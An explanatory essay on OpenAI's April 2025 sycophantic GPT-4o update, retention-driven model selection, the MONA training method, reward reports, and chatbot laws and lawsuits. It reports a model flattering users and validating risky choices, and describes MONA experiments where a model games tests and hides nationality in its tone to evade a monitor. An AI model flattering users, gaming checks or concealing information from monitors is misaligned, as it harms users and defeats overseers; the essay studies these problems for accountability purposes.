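Training still favours the honest reply at a weight of 30%, but it favours the flattering one at 35%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't include any weights. However, a small change in a weight can switch which reply training favours without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people.

The automatic tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model before launch, which it called a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI chose to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

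The two accounts differ on whether staff warned about sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In the Times account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if the team's discussion never reached the formal test results. A signed record of objections would have settled whether staff gave a warning.

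Users complained immediately. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. It returned to GG, the version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When a company corrects a model by replacing the whole version, it may have to keep a known fault to keep something useful.

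In its later post, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with personality, deception and reliability, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. This was a real change in stated policy, because OpenAI had used earlier checks on hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Commercial pressure remained, however. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote to employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

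### Two uses of feedback in one launch

OpenAI used ratings as a reward in training HH but, as far as the published accounts show, used return visits only in deciding to launch it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers, and measured success by return rates. The article describes OpenAI as optimising ChatGPT for maximum retention, which fairly describes how the company chose among versions, but there is no evidence that it used return rates as a training reward.

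The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company trains directly on retention. It is better evidence about selecting models based on retention, although the A/B tests also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could help where people eventually discover that the praise was empty. But HH did well on daily returns too, at least during the test. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would also make it even harder to trace any single reply to the decision that favoured it.

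Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was still asking who had authorised the release and what score the update had needed to pass. It also asked how OpenAI had told users that the replies they received that weekend raised safety concerns. Somebody did approve HH as a version, but they relied on averages and had no reason to know what the chatbot would tell someone who had stopped taking medication.

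### Whether ratings spread responsibility just as thinly

No rater approved the candle advice either, because a reward model pools the choices of many raters and then scores texts that none of them saw. A thumbs-up provides even less accountability, since the user who gives it follows no guideline and the company may never be able to question them. The signal OpenAI singled out after April 2025 also consisted of ratings.

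This objection is right about blame. A contractor who preferred one reply to another two years ago shouldn't answer for a response a model gives a stranger today. The company should, under either method. But the methods differ in what the company can check. With individual ratings, it can use the reward model to score the candle advice and show the same text to several people. If the reward model scores the advice highly and the people reject it, anyone who reads the advice can see the error.

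A model that predicts return visits also scores the advice, but nobody can check that score by reading the advice. The score estimates an effect on users' behaviour, and measuring that effect for a single reply would take millions of users. People can say that the advice is bad, but the prediction may still be right.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fall between ratings made under a guideline and population outcomes. Users don't follow a guideline, but each rating applies to a specific response, so a reviewer can read the thousand best-liked responses and notice that many are flattery.

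### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

The simplest fix is to let people or written standards supply the reward and to use outcomes only for testing. Meta's chatbot characters come close to this, since paid annotators supply most of the training signal. Outcome tests can then show what raters can't, such as that users abandon the long answers a guideline recommends.

The division alone isn't enough, since HH came out of a process with much the same one. If annotators rate ten candidates equally and the company ships the one with the highest retention, it has chosen by retention alone. The arrangement protects users only if someone can reject the winner and sometimes does. It also needs a measurement for each written standard. OpenAI's Model Spec had the right rule about sycophancy, but no launch test checked whether the model followed it.

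### Approving each step

A more radical repair removes distant results from training altogether. Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with everything that follows. In situation $s_i$ it favours the action $a$ that maximises

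$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Big]$$

where the sum contains all later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops that sum and maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or a model, and may take as long as needed, but must not look at what the action led to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

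For the office worker who kept coming back for unexplained spreadsheet formulas, MONA would exclude the return visit from the reward. An overseer would read the reply and judge whether an explanation would serve the worker, so training would reinforce only replies that someone had judged.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that poor code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA led to lower measured reward but better code, although both methods used the same scores for each step.

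In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this. In the third setting, a simple program could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and it learned to do this only when training took into account rewards far enough in the future.

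When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, the smuggling came back, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. They scored each loan summary by passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the decision. This result is the most relevant to retention, because a company that trained an "approval" model to predict who returns would probably undo the protection in the same way.

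MONA therefore conflicts with the method of Liang and colleagues, who improved their shopping chatbot by showing evaluators how each purchase had turned out. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight may help against flattery, but consider it the less safe strategy for very capable systems. For today's chatbots, evidence about how things turned out seems too valuable to discard. A company could compromise by having people study past outcomes and revise the guideline, so that people decide which lessons to use in training.

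MONA would not have prevented the April 2025 update, because it stops only tricks that need several steps, and a flattering reply earns a thumbs-up in one. Farquhar and colleagues state that it can't solve sycophancy, and they advise against training current systems with it because it may reduce performance. Their language-model tests also had only two steps each, far fewer than a month of conversations. Human approval of every step would be expensive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) sets up a cheaper version for the camera task, in which one trained model estimates the probability that an action is intended behaviour and another estimates the probability that it is a hack. The reward is the first probability minus the second. Someone would then have to answer for the examples used to train those models.

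### Sign-offs, reports and experiment records

Other repairs leave training unchanged and assign responsibility for the model version. In December 2025, about 40 state attorneys general wrote to the large AI companies about sycophantic and delusional output. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists their requests, which include named executives responsible for the problem, tested recall procedures and independent audits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reports that they also wanted companies to separate decisions about model safety from revenue optimisation, and notes that such letters have no legal force.

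A named executive can't read everything a version will write. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains dangerous flattery. The invented chatbot's 200,000 responses would then include about 200 such responses, but an executive who read 1,000 at random would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Reading 3,000 reduces that chance to 5% and takes 50 hours at one minute per response. Reviewers can do this for a major release, and they can find problems faster by concentrating on risky topics. The executive's signature would then mean that somebody had looked and had the power to refuse the release, a power the testers of HH lacked.

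To sign responsibly, the executive needs a record of what the company is optimising. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a record, which developers would update throughout a system's life. The record's six parts cover the system's basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the maintenance plans.

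The section on intent would have been useful in April 2025. Developers use it to list every metric in the reward, along with any others they use to tune the system. Thumbs ratings would have belonged in the first group and users' daily returns in the second, so the document would have shown that the system was being selected for retention. Developers also list oversight metrics, which they watch but don't optimise. A sycophancy score, such as the one Zhu and colleagues used, is an obvious candidate.

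Another entry covers recourse, meaning whether users can contest what the system does. The maintenance section lists events that trigger a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group entitled to an audit. A changelog records each update and the reason for it. In their example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues asked what output would make the designers take it offline and who could veto its operation.

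Reward Reports don't restore the link between a reply and a judgment, and a company can fill one in vaguely. Publishing experiment records would make it harder to be vague. For each launch, a company could publish how many candidates it tested, on how many users and for how long. It could also publish the results for every metric it chose in advance and for each group of users. The record should include the losing candidates, because the winner's measured lead is usually larger than its real lead. Nie and colleagues published much of this for Meta's characters, including the failure of version 12. But their paper appeared long after the launches, and few companies will volunteer their tests while competitors can read them.

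### What companion-chatbot laws forbid

Legislators have begun to regulate design for engagement, mostly to protect minors. California came first but ended up with the weakest rule. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the state's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". *SB 243* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for the final vote, reports that amendments significantly narrowed the requirements and removed third-party audits.

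The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. It requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to tell people that the chatbot isn't human where they might think otherwise. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. These duties don't stop a company from choosing its models by how well they retain users.

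Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further, requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. It also covers messages that answer a goodbye with simulated loneliness or an appeal to guilt, much like the replies De Freitas and colleagues collected from companion apps. Anyone who suffers a loss or injury from a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

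The goodbye rule is easy to apply, because the conversation log shows whether the chatbot wrote such a message. The rule on affirmations is harder to apply, because it depends on purpose. If a company kept HH because people returned to it, it is unclear whether anybody meant to prolong use through praise. The engineers wanted a better model, and the executives wanted more returning users. A court could infer the purpose from the choice of metric, but the company could reply that nobody asked for praise.

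The law also defines companions narrowly. It covers only products that are designed to simulate a relationship and that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. A general assistant might fall outside that definition. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* targets "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's law the most prescriptive of the three on engagement design. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

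A second California bill, as amended in June 2026, defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The word "effect" would extend the definition to flattery that nobody intended. Operators would have to prevent excessive sycophancy towards children, defined as enough to impair their autonomy or choices, and stop chatbots from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently.

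A/B tests can measure effects, so a company's own experiments could become the main evidence against it, which might tempt companies to stop measuring. To counter this, the bill required annual independent audits and documented risk assessments that use data from actual use. The attorney general would receive the audit reports in confidence, and researchers could apply for anonymised data. These arrangements would avoid some of the commercial objections to publishing experiments. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a set of child-safety bills, including limits on chatbot sessions.

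### What the lawsuits allege

Adults have to rely mainly on older law. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. By November the company faced five such suits. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and cites the company's admission that the model had become overly supportive.

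States have made similar claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI's companies. According to the Miami Herald, Florida alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations by agreeing with users, because longer conversations supply data and sell subscriptions. The state seeks to hold Altman personally responsible for putting growth ahead of safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight more states sued in October under their consumer protection laws. They accuse the company of harming children and misleading the public about its safety testing. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

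These are allegations, and the public record of the April update supports some of them better than others. It shows that OpenAI rewarded what users liked, tracked how often they returned and launched the update despite its testers' doubts. It doesn't show that anyone set out to make the model flatter people. The suits can succeed even if nobody did, provided a court finds the choice of metrics, the missing test or the company's assurances wrongful. The company would then be responsible, as would its chief executive in Florida's case, whether or not anyone approved a particular reply.

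Plaintiffs still have to connect the design to the harm. The user's chat log contains the reply, but the company's reasons for shipping that version of the model are in its own files. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, shows that states can win money and design changes in lawsuits about engagement. But a settlement doesn't decide whether it is unlawful in itself to choose a product by how often people return.
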